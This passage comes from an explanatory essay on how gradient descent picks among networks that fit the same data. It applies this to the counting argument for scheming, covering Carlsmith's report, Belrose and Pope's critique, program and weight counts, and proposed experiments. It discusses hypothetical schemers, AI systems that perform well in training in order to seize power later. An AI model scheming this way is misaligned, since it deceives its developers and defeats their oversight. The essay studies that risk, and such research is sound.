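A policy with two inputs shows why. Let s be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the other input be a positive constant k. The policy moves right if its output, w₁s + w₂k, is positive and left otherwise. If the coin is always on the right in training, every example has the inputs (1, k), and the correct move is right. Each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of (1, k) to the weights. Once the steps have added α(1, k) in total, the output for a coin on the left is its initial value plus α(k² − 1). Since α grows without limit, the policy eventually moves right, away from this coin, if k is above 1 and left, toward it, if k is below 1. The initial weights decide the outcome only if k is exactly 1.

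Guess and check gives different odds. If the two weights are independent standard normal variables, a fraction 1 − (2/π)·arctan(1/k) of the draws that fit the training data move right when the coin is on the left.

| Constant input k | Fitting random draws that move right | Gradient descent runs that move right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% |

Volume correctly predicts the most likely behaviour when k is 0.5 or 2, but greatly underestimates its odds. The full posterior is more accurate because it also assigns higher probability to weights that fit the data confidently. At k = 2 with 1,000 training examples, it gives "move right" a probability of about 99%.

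If the coin is on the left in even a small fraction of the training examples, the solution with the widest margin has w₂ = 0. Gradient descent then learns to go to the coin whatever the value of k, though it takes longer when such examples are rare. This matches the CoinRun results in direction, although those agents were highly nonlinear.

Levine adds that the standard infinite-width limits follow the linear result under certain convergence assumptions. For networks of finite width, the problem is open for every ε, including zero, even with two hidden units. One difficulty arises in the example above when the hidden units are ReLUs and k is 0.5. The units that training strengthens eventually switch off when the coin is on the left, so the move depends on units that were off for the training input or that training switched off. Their remaining weights can produce a left move in one run and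 a right move in another, so the encoding no longer determines the move.

### The counting argument for scheming

The best-known use of this kind of reasoning in AI safety concerns scheming. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI system that performs well in training to gain power later, in pursuit of goals that extend beyond the training episode. A schemer can earn the same reward in training as a system that shares its developers' aims, so developers cannot distinguish the two by their rewards.

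*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises two versions of an argument from the report. According to the strict version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

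The hazy version is that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward. Without some reason training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith finds this version more persuasive, although he admits it is "not especially principled". He presents the strict version without endorsing it as it stands.

Carlsmith also considers whether SGD approximates a Bayesian sampler. If it does, training acts like guess and check, and SGD's need to build a network in small steps makes no difference. He treats the results of Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence for this. But he guesses that the steps do matter, partly because the order in which a network learns different tasks can affect its final performance. Variation between random seeds doesn't settle the question, since repeated draws from a posterior would vary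 too.

Carlsmith thinks that a direct comparison of finished networks would probably favour non-schemers, because scheming requires extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to act. He considers scheming more likely if the path of training affects which network results, since training could arrive early at a goal that leads to scheming and then get stuck with it. Evidence that SGD samples from the posterior would therefore count against the route to scheming that he finds most likely.

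### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By that reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so SGD should select one of them.

Their example is a network trained on 992 additions of two whole numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples. If all of these were equally likely, the chance that the network learned one that gets at least half of the other sums right would be roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Real networks generalise on this task, so training is far from a uniform draw from the functions that fit.

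Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Applied to the faces of a die, it gives each a probability of one in six, but applied to the die's orientation in space, it implies that dice would come to rest on their corners. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. A "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one uniformly draws its endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. A uniform measure over goals, like one over weights, depends on the choice of coordinates.

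This refutes the strict argument as a way of getting a probability, but it does not show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but they need a measure to justify that number, just as Carlsmith needs one for his argument. Some of their reasons draw on the biases of real networks. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. That is the right sort of evidence, but nobody can turn it into odds without knowing how strong the bias is in a large trained model.

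They also argue that a system which behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter has the right aims in every sense that matters in practice. The coin game is a problem for this reply because the agents behaved well in every situation training was likely to produce, but the difference between the two goals mattered as soon as someone moved the coin.

### Counting programs or weights instead

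Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope accept that counting functions fails, but argue for counting the programs or weight settings that compute them instead. A commenter on the essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more weight settings, so this kind of count does not predict overfitting.

Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. A program for the general rule needs 20 bits, which leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute the rule. A program that memorises the training examples needs 60 bits, and the other 40 determine its answers to all other inputs. There are 2^40 of these programs, each computing a different function. Programs that compute the rule therefore outnumber programs that memorise by 2^40 to 1, even though the memorising functions outnumber the rule by the same factor.

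The same method applies to scheming. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes g bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so specifying its goal takes almost no bits, but it needs s extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to perform well in training. The odds in favour of a schemer are then about 2^(g−s) to 1. If g is 50 and s is 30, that is about a million to one, and swapping the two values makes the odds about a million to one against. The argument therefore depends on g and s, which nobody has measured in a neural network.

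One commenter argues that s should hardly count, because anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes a system that can plan and deceive, and training would have had to build that ability anyway. The commenter accepts that scheming also takes extra computation, which program length doesn't measure. This extra computation could matter more in a network, which must produce each output within a limited number of layers.

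The formula also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that one could change the goal without changing the rest. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and note that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. If they are right, there may be no free bits to count.

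Counting weight settings directly avoids assumptions about programs. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* considers every floating-point setting of an enormous transformer's weights, and expects only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs, so a selection process can make a rare outcome common.

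The commenter's count also leaves out the training data. The volume hypothesis concerns the weights that fit the data, and many examples of helpful behaviour would exclude most of the unfriendly settings on the list. Schemers would remain because they would behave helpfully on those examples, so the count should compare schemers with non-schemers among the remaining weights. Defenders and critics of counting arguments both accept that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make that comparison.

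### The regions, the measure and the evidence

Even defining the regions is difficult. Carlsmith's definition depends on why a system performs well, while the regions used in volume estimates are usually defined by the networks' outputs. Separating schemers from non-schemers by output would require inputs on which a schemer would see a good opportunity to act. Such inputs may be so rare that differences in output on them would barely change an average KL divergence.

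The measure is also unclear for a system trained in stages. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or earn rewards. If scheming arises in the later stage, the relevant starting distribution is over the networks that the first stage produces. These occupy a tiny part of parameter space, so a count over all random weights could give very different odds of scheming from a count over weights near a pre-trained model.

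The evidence that training follows the prior measure comes mostly from small classifiers tested on inputs similar to their training data. It may be a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs, where Belrose and Scherlis found that the initial weights had lasting effects. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is more relevant because its two rules differ only outside the training data, but training seemed to follow λ only loosely.

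EleutherAI's comparison of aligned and misaligned language models doesn't give the odds of one behaviour against the other, because other researchers had deliberately trained the misaligned models, so the two behaviours did not fit the same data. Levine mentions that estimators related to λ have found tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-parameter language model, but finding a structure doesn't give those odds either.

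A more direct test would start with two language models that have equal loss on the same fine-tuning data but behave differently in a situation absent from it. Researchers would estimate each model's volume or λ on that data and record the predicted odds. They would then fine-tune many fresh copies with different random seeds and count how often each behaviour appeared.
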